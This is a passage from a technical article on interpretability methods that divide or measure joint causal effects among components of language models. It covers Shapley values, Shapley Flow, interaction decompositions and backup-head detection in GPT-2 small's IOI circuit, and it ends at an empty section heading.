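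But even additive scores can lead to different circuits at different levels of detail. Li and Subramani took the top 10% of nodes on each example and looked for those that recurred in at least half of a task's examples. The recurring nodes made up a median of 88.6% of each example's circuit when the nodes were heads and whole MLP layers, scored with EAP-IG, but only 3.9% when they were MLP neurons. The circuits of heads and layers were also barely specific to their tasks, since removing a task's own circuit lowered accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than removing another task's. The neuron circuits were much more specific.

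An MLP layer can score highly on every prompt because a different small set of its neurons is active each time. The layer then looks like a stable, general-purpose component, while its neurons look specialised and rarely reused.

### Counting an effect twice

Grouping concerns components side by side. When one component feeds another, a second problem arises, even in a linear model.

Suppose neuron A has activation a, a later neuron B computes b = 2a, and the output is a + b. The clean prompt raises a from 0 to 1, so the joint effect is 3. We can ask three questions about the two neurons.

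| Question | A | B | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| What does patching it do if later components recompute? | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| What does patching it do if later components stay fixed? | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| What does it add beyond what it received? | 3 | 0 | 3 |

Ordinary patching answers the first question, and its results sum to 5 because the effect of 2 that runs from A through B is counted for both. Averaging over the two patching orders splits that effect equally, so A gets 2 and B gets 1, which sum to 3. If we did not count B as a player, A would get all 3. When percentages of effects are summed over many layers, as in the tool-calling study described earlier, the same effect may be counted again at every layer it passes through.

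The second kind of measurement avoids the overlap by crediting each neuron only with its direct effect on the output. Comparing the first two kinds can reveal a route that an effect takes through the model. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026) studies how a model makes verbs agree with their subjects. It intervenes on a neuron and measures the whole downstream effect, then repeats the intervention while holding one later head's value input fixed. If the effect shrinks, part of it was passing through that head.

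Holding everything fixed is less useful for dividing the effect of a whole circuit. If N contained every head and MLP layer, v(S) would depend only on the sum of their outputs to the residual stream. For logits, the final normalisation would be the only remaining non-linear step, so the shares would be almost unambiguous. But the S-inhibition heads of the IOI circuit would get credit only for their direct effect on the output. Their effect through the name movers would be credited to the name movers, whose clean activations already include it.

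The third question comes from Janzing, Blöbaum and colleagues (2021), in *Quantifying intrinsic causal contributions via structure preserving interventions*. Their example is a train that leaves late because it waited for another late train. Running the waiting train on time would have helped later passengers, even though that train may have added no delay of its own. They therefore separate what a variable adds from what it inherits. This distinction doesn't help much inside a network, because the prompt determines every activation and all the credit would go to the prompt, with none to any head.

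### Why Shapley values do not pass through layers

Gradients combine easily across layers. If x affects the output through h, that path contributes the derivative of the output with respect to h times the derivative of h with respect to x. Adding the contributions of all paths gives the derivative of the output with respect to x. Backpropagation uses this rule, the chain rule, to work backwards one layer at a time, which gives the same result as differentiating the whole network at once.

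The chain rule does not hold for Shapley values in general, as Ancona, Öztireli and Gross (2019) point out in *Explaining Deep Neural Networks with a Polynomial Time Algorithm for Shapley Values Approximation*. DeepSHAP, a fast method for explaining neural networks, still applies it by dividing the output among the last layer's activations and then dividing each activation's credit among its own inputs.

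Sundararajan and Najmi give an example in which dividing credit layer by layer violates symmetry and makes the shares depend on the network's internal arrangement. Suppose a network computes x₁x₂x₃ by first calculating h = x₁x₂ and then multiplying by x₃. At the last step, h and x₃ get 1/2 each. Dividing h's half equally gives x₁ and x₂ 1/4 each. A network that first multiplies x₂ and x₃ would instead give 1/2 to x₁ and 1/4 to each of the others. The shares sum to 1 in both networks, but applying the Shapley formula directly to the function they both compute gives each input 1/3.

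The merging problem recurs at the last step, where h represents two inputs but counts as one player. This is why the shares match the Owen values above. The direct calculation includes the orders 1-3-2 and 2-3-1, in which x₃ changes between x₁ and x₂, but the layer-by-layer calculation has no counterpart to these orders.

*Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values* (Chen, Lundberg and Lee, 2021) extends the layer-by-layer approach to chains of separate models. For example, a bank's loan model may use a credit score from another company, and neither firm may be willing to share its model. The only practical option is then to pass credit for the final output backwards through the chain. At each stage, the rule calculates the credit per unit of change in an intermediate value and uses it to divide that value's credit among its inputs, so the total stays the same.

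If the intermediate value doesn't change, the rule sets the credit per unit to zero. Suppose h = x₁ − x₂, the output equals h, and both inputs rise from 0 to 1. Both inputs then get zero credit, which correctly adds up to the total change in the output, even though patching x₁ alone would raise the output by 1 and patching x₂ alone would lower it by 1.

### Integrated gradients across layers

Integrated gradients does not combine easily across layers, even though it uses slopes. The first obstacle is the baseline, because two layers divide the same total only if the first layer's baseline produces the second layer's baseline.

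Suppose a neuron computes b = a², and the output equals b. On the prompt of interest a is 3, and on the reference prompts it is 1 or 3 equally often. Replacing a with its average, 2, gives an output of 4, so the effect to divide at the earlier layer is 9 − 4 = 5. But the average of b is 5, so replacing b with its average gives an effect of only 9 − 5 = 4 to divide at the later layer. Replacing activations with zero can also give different totals at different layers, because some functions, such as the sigmoid, turn an input of 0 into a nonzero output (1/2 for the sigmoid).

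Taking both baselines from one corrupted run solves this. A researcher with many reference prompts can run each one through every stage and then average the shares, as Chen, Lundberg and Lee do. In the example, the two reference prompts leave 8 and 0 to divide, an average of 4 in both layers.

Even when the totals are equal, however, the individual shares can differ. In the network that computes h = x₁x₂ and then hx₃, applying integrated gradients one layer at a time gives x₁ the same 1/4 as before. The average slope of the output in h and the average slope of h in x₁ are both 1/2, so their product is 1/4. The direct method instead averages the product of the slopes, t², which gives 1/3. The results differ because the chain rule holds at each point on the route, but the average of a product generally doesn't equal the product of the averages.

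Conductance avoids this error by applying the chain rule at every point before averaging. It gives x₁ its share of 1/3 and h a share of 2/3, which is the sum of the shares of h's two inputs. However, h must then follow the bent path that the earlier layer produces, which has the problems described earlier.

### Shapley Flow

Another approach credits the connections between components instead of the components themselves. Wang, Wiens and Lundberg (2021) developed this in *Shapley Flow* for causal graphs of a model's input variables, such as one in which age affects blood pressure and both affect a prediction of survival. But the method applies to any graph without loops.

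In the example with neurons A and B, the edge into A gets 3, the edge from A to the output gets 1, and the edges from A to B and from B to the output get 2 each. These values show B's effect both as part of A's effect and as B's own. The effect is counted twice only if someone adds the values of edges on the same path.

To make this precise, Wang and colleagues consider cuts. A cut divides the graph into an input side and an output side, with every crossing edge pointing towards the output. Besides linearity and a dummy axiom, they require two properties:

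- Efficiency: the credits of the edges crossing any cut sum to the whole change in output.
- Boundary consistency: an edge that crosses two different cuts gets the same credit whichever cut we use to calculate it.

Together these imply that credit flows like water through pipes, with as much leaving each intermediate component as entering it.

Wang and colleagues show by counterexample that the obvious way to calculate the credits, letting the edges deliver their new values one at a time and averaging over all possible orders, violates boundary consistency. Their graph has four edges. Edge d carries a new value to a component A, and edges b and c then carry A's value to the output by two routes. Edge a reaches the output from elsewhere. Edge a belongs to two cuts, one crossing a and d and the other crossing a, b and c.

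In their game, the output depends on the order in which values arrive, unlike a network's output. But an ordinary function leads to the same conclusion. Let each letter also stand for the value its edge has delivered, 0 before and 1 after, and let the output be a(b + c − 2bc). The output is 1 only if a and exactly one of b and c have arrived. Since b and c can't deliver A's new value before d does, there are eight possible orders.

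| Order | Credit of a | Credit of b | Credit of c | Depth-first? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a, d, b, c | 0 | 1 | −1 | yes |
| a, d, c, b | 0 | −1 | 1 | yes |
| d, b, c, a | 0 | 0 | 0 | yes |
| d, c, b, a | 0 | 0 | 0 | yes |
| d, a, b, c | 0 | 1 | −1 | no |
| d, a, c, b | 0 | −1 | 1 | no |
| d, b, a, c | 1 | 0 | −1 | no |
| d, c, a, b | 1 | −1 | 0 | no |
| Average of all eight | 1/4 | −1/8 | −1/8 | |

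At the cut through a, b and c, edge a gets a credit of 1/4. At the cut through a and d, everything beyond the cut responds at once, so b and c always pass on their changes together. The output therefore stays at zero, and edge a gets no credit.

The disagreement comes from the last two orders, in which a arrives after A's new value has reached the output by one route but not the other. The first cut treats A and everything after it as a single unit, so it can't represent this state.

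Wang and colleagues solve this by averaging only over the orders that every cut can represent. These are the depth-first orders, in which each new value propagates to the output along every route before any other update begins. Four of the eight orders are depth-first, and edge a's average credit over those four is zero, as it is at the other cut. They prove that averaging over depth-first orders is the only method that satisfies all their axioms.

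The method also fixes the problem in the product example. Each input gets 1/3 of the credit whether the network computes (x₁x₂)x₃ or x₁(x₂x₃), because the method propagates each input's change all the way to the output before changing the next input. In the first network, the edge leaving x₁x₂ gets 2/3.

But this coherence holds only when the added detail is downstream. Suppose a new upstream component controls x₁ and x₂ but not x₃. The depth-first rule now updates x₁ and x₂ one after the other, and the shares become 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2. (Wang and colleagues prove that Shapley Flow gives Owen values when the graph is a tree.) A neuron's credit therefore depends on how much of the earlier network the researcher includes in the graph. Similarly, in Janzing and colleagues' Shapley-based measure, leaving out an intermediate variable can change the contribution of an earlier one.

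Computation is also an obstacle, because a depth-first pass follows every path from the source to the output. GPT-2 small has 12 attention layers and 12 MLP layers, and each can feed every later one. Even without separating heads or token positions, that makes 2²⁴ paths, or about 17 million, for a single order. Wang and colleagues averaged over 10,000 orders, but on much smaller graphs.

### How this relates to consistency in cost sharing

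Boundary consistency resembles the consistency rule in cost sharing, under which settling one component's share leaves the others unchanged. Friedman proves that a method is consistent if it follows an "associative" path, a condition on how the routes to different end points fit together. Friedman adds in *Weak and strong consistency in additive cost sharing* that a much weaker form requires only "separable" paths.

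Consistency carries over to networks for components in a single layer. Friedman's setting assumes costs that never fall, but the straight-line method is consistent without this assumption. For a product of powers such as x₁²x₂x₃, the method divides credit in proportion to the exponents, so component 1 gets half and components 2 and 3 get a quarter each. Subtracting component 1's share leaves half of the original product, and dividing that between components 2 and 3 by exponent still gives each a quarter of the original. The same calculation works for any product of powers and for sums of them with positive or negative coefficients. Such sums can approximate any smooth function and its slopes as closely as we like. Shapley values are consistent for every v, including those that fall as more components become clean.

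The connection to cuts is only an analogy. In cost sharing, one agent's demand doesn't cause another's, so the theory has no counterpart to an early head changing a later head's activation. Friedman's theorem compares problems with different numbers of agents, not different cuts through a graph.

Consistency does not ensure coherence under grouping either. Shapley-Shubik is consistent, yet it gives the head in the first example 1/2 or 2/3 depending on whether we merge its neurons. The straight-line method is also consistent and gives the head the same credit either way, but it gives x₁ 1/4 or 1/3 depending on whether we calculate credit layer by layer or all at once.

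## Measuring joint effects instead of dividing them

Every method for dividing a joint effect has to assign the interaction terms to individual components. An experimenter can instead report these terms separately, alongside the single effects. For min(1, x₁ + x₂), each head has a single effect of 1 and the interaction term is −1. For x₁x₂, each head has a single effect of 0 and the interaction term is 1. The three numbers sum to the joint effect of 1 in both cases. A reader can tell from them, but not from equal shares of 1/2, that the first two heads are redundant and the second two depend on each other.

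### The Redwood decomposition

*Generalized Wick Decompositions* (MacLeod, Nitishinskaya and Shlegeris, 2023) develops a version of this idea that compares the input of interest with a distribution of reference inputs instead of one corrupted prompt. Each term in the decomposition measures how much it matters that certain components have their actual values rather than values drawn from that distribution.

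Their basic example is a product of two variables. Let X and Y be the values of x and y on a random reference prompt, and let E denote the average over such prompts. Then

xy = E[XY] + E[Y](x − E[X]) + E[X](y − E[Y]) + W(x, y).

The first term is the average output on the reference prompts. The second is the effect of x when y is average, and the third is the effect of y when x is average. W is whatever remains, which works out to

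W(x, y) = (x − E[X])(y − E[Y]) − Cov(X, Y).

In a post introducing the paper, MacLeod and colleagues interpret W as how much "more together" the two values are than we would expect from the covariance of the reference distribution.

In the earlier example, two neurons have activations 3 and 2 on the prompt of interest. On the reference prompts, their activations are 1 and 0 or 3 and 4, equally often. Both averages are 2 and the covariance is 2. In the resulting decomposition, 6 = 6 + 2 + 0 − 2, neuron 1 contributes 2, neuron 2 contributes 0, and their interaction contributes −2. Splitting the interaction equally would give the neurons shares of 1 and −1, which are the Shapley values when both reference activations come from the same prompt. Those shares suggest that neuron 2 lowers the output, although its activation equals its reference average.

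The same construction works for any function f of two variables:

W(x, y) = f(x, y) − E f(x, Y) − E f(X, y) + 2 E f(X, Y′) − E f(X, Y).

Here X and Y come from the same reference prompt, and Y′ comes from an independent one. If there is only one corrupted prompt, the last two terms combine into one, and W is the ordinary interaction term of the pair.

With several reference prompts, the ordinary formula and W can give interactions of opposite sign. In the example, the ordinary formula gives 6 − 6 − 4 + 6 = 2, whereas W is −2. The two neurons are high or low together on the reference prompts, and patching only one breaks this correlation, which lowers the average output by 2. The ordinary formula includes this loss in both single effects, so subtracting them adds 2 to the interaction twice. A reported interaction is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the formula and reference prompts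 used.

For more than two components, MacLeod and colleagues define each term as what remains after subtracting all lower-order terms. They also decompose the average output over a distribution. The interaction of two components is then E f(X, Y) − E f(X, Y′), which is the covariance when f is a product. They call it the generalised covariance, though it lacks some properties of ordinary covariance. For example, doubling X need not double it.

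Researchers can check whether interactions exist without computing all these terms. MacLeod and colleagues suggest ablating a set of similar heads together, such as previous-token heads, and comparing the effect with the sum of the effects of ablating each head alone. A mismatch proves that some of the heads interact but doesn't show which ones, while a match means either that there are no interactions or that they cancel out. MacLeod and colleagues add that anyone who doesn't measure interactions is assuming that they are zero.

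### Joint effects in the IOI circuit

Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove a similar decomposition for noising. Let NIE(M) again be the loss from corrupting component M alone in a clean run. Then for any set C of components,

loss from corrupting C = Σ NIE(M) + Σ xINT(T),

where the first sum runs over the members of C and the second over all its subsets with at least two members. For two components A and B, the cross-interaction xINT(A, B) is the loss from corrupting both minus the two separate losses.

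This is the same expansion into interaction terms, but it starts from the clean run and counts losses, so the sign for a pair is reversed. In the toy cases, the cross-interaction is +1 for redundant heads and −1 for mutually dependent heads. The theorem also implies that the noising and denoising effects of each individual head are not enough to predict the effect of corrupting several heads at once.

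For example, Vaidyanathan and colleagues corrupted groups of heads in GPT-2 small's IOI circuit on 1,000 prompt pairs, using the pABC prompts with three unrelated names.

| Heads corrupted | Loss in logit difference |
|---|---|
| The circuit's 26 heads | 4.75 |
| The other 118 heads | 1.44 |
| All 144 heads | 3.68 |

Corrupting every head lowers the logit difference less than corrupting the circuit alone, both on average and in 860 of the 1,000 pairs. The cross-interaction between the two groups is −2.52. While the circuit is intact, the other 118 heads help the model, and corrupting them lowers the logit difference by 1.44. Once the circuit is corrupted, those heads push the model towards the wrong name, and corrupting them raises the logit difference by 1.08.

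Dividing the effect would hide this. With the two groups as players, the Shapley value of the other heads is the average of 1.44 and −1.08, or 0.18. That is about 5% of the joint effect, so these heads would seem to hardly matter.

Interactions also explain why noising and denoising each miss a different part of the circuit. Wang and colleagues found that four of the eight backup name movers behave much like the regular name movers. Denoising ranks these four between 4th and 12th among all heads, but noising ranks them between 15th and 128th, so keeping only the top 26 heads under noising could exclude some of them. Noising puts all nine previous-token, duplicate-token and induction heads in the top 26, but denoising puts only head 5.5 there, in 19th place.

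### Which heads interact

A head's INT measures its interaction with the rest of the model as a whole. Vaidyanathan and colleagues computed cross-interactions for particular heads and groups to find where that interaction comes from.

The cross-interaction is negative for all 36 pairs of an S-inhibition head and one of the nine heads that detect repetition, ranging from −0.004 to −0.503. Each head has less effect once the other is corrupted, as we would expect if the repetition-detecting heads pass their signal to the S-inhibition heads.

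The backup heads were less predictable. Four of them have a negative INT, which suggests that they duplicate the name movers and should become more important when the name movers are corrupted. But corrupting the name movers makes almost no difference to three of the four (10.10, 10.1 and 9.0), whose cross-interactions are at most 0.02 in size. Head 10.2 has a small INT of −0.07, yet its noising effect rises from 0.05 to 0.31 once the name movers are corrupted. A head can therefore be a real backup even if its INT is near zero, while a clearly negative INT can come from redundancy with something other than the name movers.

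A positive cross-interaction can indicate dependence rather than redundancy when a head's own effect is negative. Negative name movers have negative effects of their own and positive cross-interactions with all four S-inhibition heads. Corrupting S-inhibition head 8.6 halves the harm done by negative name mover 10.7, from −1.25 to −0.62, so the harm depends on the S-inhibition signal. Corrupting the name movers turns head 10.7's effect positive, at +0.27.

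### Self-repair and conditional co-ablation

In self-repair, a model compensates for the loss of a component. This compensation comes partly from backup components and partly from normalisation, because removing one component can rescale what the others contribute.

*Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu et al., 2026) measures how much backup heads compensate for the loss of name mover heads in indirect object identification (IOI). Setting the outputs of the three name movers to zero lowers the logit difference only from 2.57 to 2.29, because the direct contribution of the eight backups rises from 0.57 to 1.68. Removing both groups together does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the damage from removing each group alone.

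Their method, CoAx, looks for such backups. A researcher first supplies a primary set, such as the name movers. CoAx then scores every other head as follows:

1. Ablate the head in the intact model and record how all the output logits change.
2. Ablate the primary set, then ablate the head as well, and record the further change.
3. Measure the size of both changes and subtract the first from the second.

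The size of a change in the logits is its variance across the vocabulary, with each token weighted by its probability in the intact model. Adding the same amount to every logit doesn't change the predictions and has a size of zero. The calculation doesn't require knowing the correct answer. For the 141 candidate heads in GPT-2 small, it takes 283 runs in addition to the clean one.

The expansion into interaction terms shows what the second ablation reveals. The head's effect changes by the sum of all interaction terms, of every order, that link it to members of the primary set. Two runs per head give this sum without measuring each term separately. However, terms can cancel within it, and CoAx compares only sizes, so a head whose effect merely changes sign scores zero. Backup 11.2 might be hard to find for this reason, since its effect on the logit difference changes from negative to positive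 when the name movers fail. (CoAx measures all the logits, so the comparison is only rough.)

#### Why the intact model may not be enough

Gong and colleagues prove that a perfectly dormant backup can look exactly like an irrelevant head in the intact model. Let q be 1 while the primary set works and 0 after its removal. Let b be the activation of a backup and n that of an irrelevant head, both equal to 1 in the intact model. Suppose the output depends on

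q + (1 − q)b.

When q is 1, the output is 1 whatever b is. Ablating the backup has no effect, its gradient is zero, and its activation is the same as the irrelevant head's, so any score based on these three facts must be the same for both heads. When q is 0, the output equals b, so ablating the backup destroys the output, while ablating the irrelevant head still has no effect.

The expression expands to q + b − qb, which is the earlier toy case of two redundant heads. The result applies to scores that measure one head at a time in the intact model. It doesn't apply to Shapley values, which also measure the backup's effect without the primary set and would give the backup a share of 1/2 here. It also doesn't rule out scores that compare heads with one another in the intact model, one of which does very well in practice.

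#### How well it finds backups

Gong and colleagues tested whether the method ranks the eight backups above the other heads. The table gives the ROC-AUC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen backup ranks above a randomly chosen other head. Random guessing would score 0.5.

| Score | What it uses | ROC-AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Single ablation | Intact model | 0.603 |
| GradDrop (from AtP\*) | Intact model | 0.665 |
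| Size of effect once the name movers are gone | Ablated model | 0.758 |
| Change in GradDrop score | Both | 0.938 |
| CoAx | Both | 0.941 |
| Similarity of activity to the name movers | Intact model | 0.93 |

Comparing the two states matters much more than how effects are measured, since the change in a gradient score works almost as well as CoAx. Recovery also depends on removing the right heads. When Gong and colleagues removed other sets of three heads whose removal did similar damage, the score fell to 0.40.

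The last row weakens the practical case for the second ablation, because checking which heads tend to be active together with the name movers on intact runs finds the backups nearly as well. The labels also favour methods like CoAx, because Wang and colleagues identified the backups by their direct effects after knocking out the name movers. Ranking heads by the change in that direct effect scores 0.971. Three of the eight labelled backups are the heads whose effects barely changed in Vaidyanathan and colleagues' experiment, though that experiment corrupted the name movers instead of setting them to zero.

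A high AUC still leaves mistakes near the top of the list, because only eight of the 141 candidates are backups. Four of CoAx's top eight heads are labelled backups. However, the top eight do seem to carry out repair. When Gong and colleagues removed the name movers and held these eight heads at their intact outputs, so that the heads could not respond to the removal, the logit difference fell by a further 0.90. Doing the same to eight random heads lowered it by 0.27 on average, with a wide spread.

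#### Completing a circuit

A circuit is complete in this sense if removing components affects it as it affects the full model. Gong and colleagues removed the name movers from the full model and from a circuit, with the heads outside the circuit replaced by their mean outputs. They defined incompleteness as the gap between the two resulting drops in logit difference.

| Circuit | Incompleteness |
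|---|---|
| Primary circuit, without backups | 0.474 |
| With eight random heads | 0.499 |
| With the labelled backups | 0.300 |
| With CoAx's top eight | 0.236 |
| With the eight largest effects after removal | 0.181 |

CoAx halves the incompleteness, but choosing the heads with the largest effects after the removal reduces it more. Gong and colleagues reply that those heads match the backups less well. Knocking out those heads together with the name movers gives a logit difference 1.71 away from the result of knocking out the labelled backups, compared with 0.99 for CoAx. Random heads are closer than the largest-effect heads, at 1.24, so this measure alone is not very convincing.

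The evidence beyond IOI name movers is weaker. CoAx scores correlated positively with directly measured repair in 11 of 12 further tests on four mechanisms, but the mean rank correlation was only 0.12. Gong and colleagues also completed circuits of induction heads in eight other models from six families. CoAx beat random heads in all eight models, and beat each model's next-strongest induction heads, a harder comparison, in five.

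### One score per pair

CoAx requires a researcher to know which heads to remove first. Several methods instead give every pair a score by extending the ones that divide effects among single components.

- The Shapley interaction index averages the interaction of a pair over the possible states of the other components, with weights like those of the Shapley value. An interaction term of order k contributes 1/(k − 1) of its value to every pair in it.
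- The Shapley-Taylor index has a maximum order, which the researcher chooses. It reports the terms below that order unchanged and splits each higher term equally among its subsets of the maximum size.
- Integrated Hessians apply integrated gradients twice, first to the output and then to each component's share. For x₁x₂, each component's share of 1/2 splits into two quarters. Two of the quarters count as interaction, and each component keeps one for itself.

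These methods give different results even for simple functions. The following scores are for a behaviour that needs three heads at once, so that F = x₁x₂x₃.

| Method | Each head | Each pair | Sum of these six scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley-Taylor, up to order three | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Shapley-Taylor, up to order two | 0 | 1/3 | 1 |
| Shapley interaction index | 1/3 | 1/2 | 5/2 |
| Integrated Hessians | 1/9 | 2/9 | 1 |

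The head scores in the third row are ordinary Shapley values. No two heads have any effect without the third, yet three of the four rows have a nonzero interaction score for every pair. In the first row, these scores are zero because the whole effect of 1 is in a separate score for the triple.

### The three-way XOR

*The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions* states this disagreement as a theorem about three-way XOR, or parity. This function takes three bits and outputs 1 if an odd number of them are 1. Absent inputs take random values.

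Knowing one or two of the bits doesn't help predict the output, because the remaining bits are equally likely to make it 0 or 1. The average output is therefore 1/2 for every coalition except the full one, where it is 0 or 1. All single and pair terms are zero, and the triple term is +1/2 or −1/2.

According to the theorem, one family of indices, which includes Shapley-Taylor, gives every pair a value of zero and so misses the effect. Another family, which includes the Shapley interaction index, represents the effect as three nonexistent pair effects, each +1/4 or −1/4.

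The result for Shapley-Taylor holds only if its maximum order is at least three. With a maximum order of two, the formula splits the triple term among the three pairs and gives each +1/6 or −1/6. With a maximum order of three, the index reports the effect under the triple. The problem in the theorem therefore comes from looking only at pairs, and a researcher can avoid it by including higher orders. The paper presents the theorem as an exact failure on one function, not as a general impossibility.

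### Unique, redundant and synergistic parts

The paper's remedy is to give each component three numbers instead of one. Measure how much component i adds in every possible state of the others, and record three values: the smallest, the largest, and the amount it adds when all the others are absent. Then

- the unique part is the smallest amount;
- the redundant part is the amount added alone minus the smallest;
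- the synergistic part is the largest amount minus the amount added alone.

For two heads, this distinguishes the toy cases that the Shapley value treats alike.

| | Unique | Redundant | Synergistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ + x₂ | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| min(1, x₁ + x₂) | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| x₁x₂ | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The three parts sum to the most that the component ever adds, so they are not shares of the joint effect. They also don't identify which other components it interacts with, since a head in x₁x₂x₃ gets the same three numbers as a head in x₁x₂. To identify these, the paper scores each pair separately, recording its largest positive and largest negative interaction across all states of the other components.

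#### Ten heads in GPT-2 small

The paper calculates these parts for real heads from its measurements of all 1,024 subsets of ten IOI heads. Absent heads were replaced with their mean outputs, and the procedure was repeated for five samples of prompts, which took about 21 minutes on an ordinary processor. The table gives some results in units of logit difference.

| Head | Role | Alone | Unique | Redundant | Synergistic |
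|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9 | Name mover | −0.052 | −0.271 | 0.219 | 0.586 |
| 9.6 | Name mover | 0.153 | −1.214 | 1.368 | 0.038 |
| 10.0 | Name mover | −0.235 | −0.245 | 0.010 | 1.018 |
| 8.6 | S-inhibition | 0.467 | 0.320 | 0.147 | 1.348 |
| 5.5 | Induction | 0.369 | 0.222 | 0.148 | 1.139 |

Induction head 5.5 and the S-inhibition heads have the strongest synergy of any two roles, which fits the known circuit, where head 5.5 feeds into the S-inhibition heads. The strongest redundancy is between head 5.5 and duplicate-token head 3.0, which detect the same repetition in different ways.

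Head 9.9 adds almost nothing alone in the ten-head experiment, yet it had by far the largest denoising effect in Vaidyanathan and colleagues' measurements. The results probably differ because the experiments isolate the head differently. Vaidyanathan and colleagues pasted in the output that head 9.9 had produced on the clean prompt, after receiving the S-inhibition signal. In the ten-head experiment, the head recomputes its output while the S-inhibition heads are absent, so it has little information about which name to copy.

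The results for name movers also depend on which heads are included. In the paper's ten-head figures, name-mover pairs have an average synergy of 0.272 and an average redundancy of 0.165, although the paper describes heads with the same role as mainly redundant. In an extension to all 26 heads of the circuit, which also counts head 10.10 as a name mover, average redundancy (0.236) is higher than average synergy (0.203).

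The labels can also mislead. In the 26-head analysis, negative name mover 10.7 has the largest redundant part of any head, 3.07. This is the difference between the 1.05 it adds alone and the 2.02 it subtracts in its worst state, so it doesn't show that other heads can replace it. Because the unique and synergistic parts depend on a minimum and a maximum, a single unusual combination of heads can determine either of them.

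### Too many terms

Leaving interactions undivided produces a term for every set of components, so the number of terms grows exponentially, like the number of runs needed for exact Shapley values. Stopping at pairs is more realistic. GPT-2 small has 10,296 pairs of heads, so measuring them all takes roughly 10,000 runs per prompt, but including triples adds another 487,344 terms.

How much of a joint effect the pair terms capture depends on the behaviour. In Gong and colleagues' experiment, a version of CoAx that used only pair terms found the backups with a score of 0.927, close to the full method's 0.941, but for a three-way XOR the pair terms capture none of it.

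Grouping the heads also reduces the number of runs. With the seven groups that Wang and colleagues identified in the IOI circuit, 2⁷ = 128 runs per prompt would be enough to measure every interaction between groups. However, a researcher has to know the groups first, and Wang and colleagues found some of them by knocking out combinations of heads. Vaidyanathan and colleagues hope that interaction terms can guide such searches, but don't expect them to replace the searches.

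### Interactions relative to what?

Interaction terms also depend on whether an experimenter starts from the clean or the corrupted run. For x₁x₂, denoising gives single effects of 0 and 0 and an interaction of 1. Noising gives single losses of 1 and 1 and an interaction of −1, the same values that denoising gives for min(1, x₁ + x₂). A reader who doesn't know the direction of patching therefore can't tell whether the two heads depend on each other or are redundant.

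The choice of corrupted input matters even more. If the clean input to the three-way XOR is 1, 1, 1, so that the output is 1, different corrupted inputs produce entirely different lists for the same function.

| Reference input | Single terms | Pair terms | Triple term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random bits | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 1/2 |
| 0, 0, 0 | 1, 1, 1 | −2, −2, −2 | 4 |
| 0, 1, 1 | 1, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 0 |

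In the second row, patching one bit turns the output on, also patching a second turns it off, and also patching the third turns it on again. In the last row, only the first bit differs between the two inputs, so it accounts for the whole effect and no interaction is visible. Each list is correct for its own pair of inputs. The interactions also depend on the choice of inputs in the IOI task, on a smaller scale, where replacing the names with unrelated ones produces large interactions and swapping them produces almost none.

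## Whether shares predict what removing components will do

Researchers who divide an effect among components usually want to know which components the behaviour depends on. The direct test is to ablate some components, here by noising, and measure how much the effect falls. If shares predicted the results of ablations, removing a head with a share of 1/2 would reduce the effect by 1/2.

The two toy cases show that shares don't predict what removing components will do. Shapley values and integrated gradients give each head 1/2 in both cases, so the predictions are identical.

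| Heads removed | Loss forecast by the shares | Actual loss for min(1, x₁ + x₂) | Actual loss for x₁x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either one | 1/2 | 0 | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Choosing other numbers wouldn't solve the problem. Any forecast that adds a constant and one score for each clean head has an interaction term of zero. If the real interaction term is I, the errors in the four states must account for all of it, so at least one of them is |I|/4 or larger in absolute value.

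Complete shares give a forecast with a larger worst error. The forecast is exact when both heads are corrupted and when both are clean, so the errors in the other two states must add up to I, and at least one of them is |I|/2 or more in size. For min(1, x₁ + x₂), the complete forecast is wrong by 1/2 when exactly one head is clean. A forecast of 1/4 plus 1/2 per clean head is wrong by only 1/4 in every state, but it no longer gives the right total when both heads are clean.

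### Choosing which components to keep

A researcher who wants a circuit may need only a ranking, from which to keep the top few components. Shares can fail at this too. Suppose heads 1 and 2 are redundant and head 3 makes a separate, smaller contribution:

v = 10 · min(1, x₁ + x₂) + 4x₃

The Shapley values are 5, 5 and 4, and integrated gradients gives the same shares. Keeping the two heads with the largest shares preserves an effect of 10, but keeping heads 1 and 3 preserves all 14.

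Patching one head at a time doesn't reliably help. Denoising gives the three heads scores of 10, 10 and 4, which lead to the same poor pair. Noising gives them 0, 0 and 4, so a researcher who could keep only one head would choose head 3 and preserve 4 instead of 10.

The best order is 1, 3, 2 (or 2, 3, 1), but no method that satisfies symmetry can produce it, because heads 1 and 2 must get equal scores and head 3 can't rank between them. Symmetry is reasonable for dividing credit, but it makes choosing a circuit harder, because the second of two redundant heads adds nothing once the first is included.

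When heads depend on one another, there may be no ranking that gives the best circuit at every size. If v = 6x₁x₂ + 2x₃, the best single head is head 3, but the best pair is heads 1 and 2. No ranking can produce both circuits, because a larger circuit taken from a ranking contains every smaller one.

### A theorem about complete and linear methods

Shares might predict the effects of removal better in trained networks than in these examples. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2024) prove in *Impossibility theorems for feature attribution* that completeness and linearity can't guarantee this. They study a model's input features and ask counterfactual questions, such as whether a small increase in one feature would raise the output.

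The theorem shows that, in the worst case, someone who answers a yes-or-no question from the shares alone is no more likely to say yes when the answer is yes than when it is no, so they do no better than random guessing.

The theorem has two main conditions. First, the possible models must include functions that behave in either way near the input of interest and vary freely elsewhere, a condition neural networks easily meet. Second, the question must concern a neighbourhood of the input small enough that the function can still vary freely between it and the baseline.

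A function of one feature illustrates the idea of the proof. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (Taimeskhanov and Garreau, 2025) shows that completeness and the dummy axiom then assign that feature the whole change from the baseline. Suppose f rises steadily from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input and keeps rising beyond it. Suppose g also starts at 0 but climbs to 1.1 shortly before the input, then falls through 1 at the input and keeps falling. The feature's share is 1 in both cases, but a small increase in the feature raises f and lowers g. A rule based on the share alone therefore can't tell the two functions apart better than chance.

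When a function is a sum of one-variable functions, the same construction works for each feature separately, so any list of shares is compatible with any combination of local behaviours.

This is a worst-case result, so shares may still be informative about a particular network. But in experiments with trained models, Bilodeau and colleagues also found that common methods often performed close to random guessing.

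### What changes for internal components

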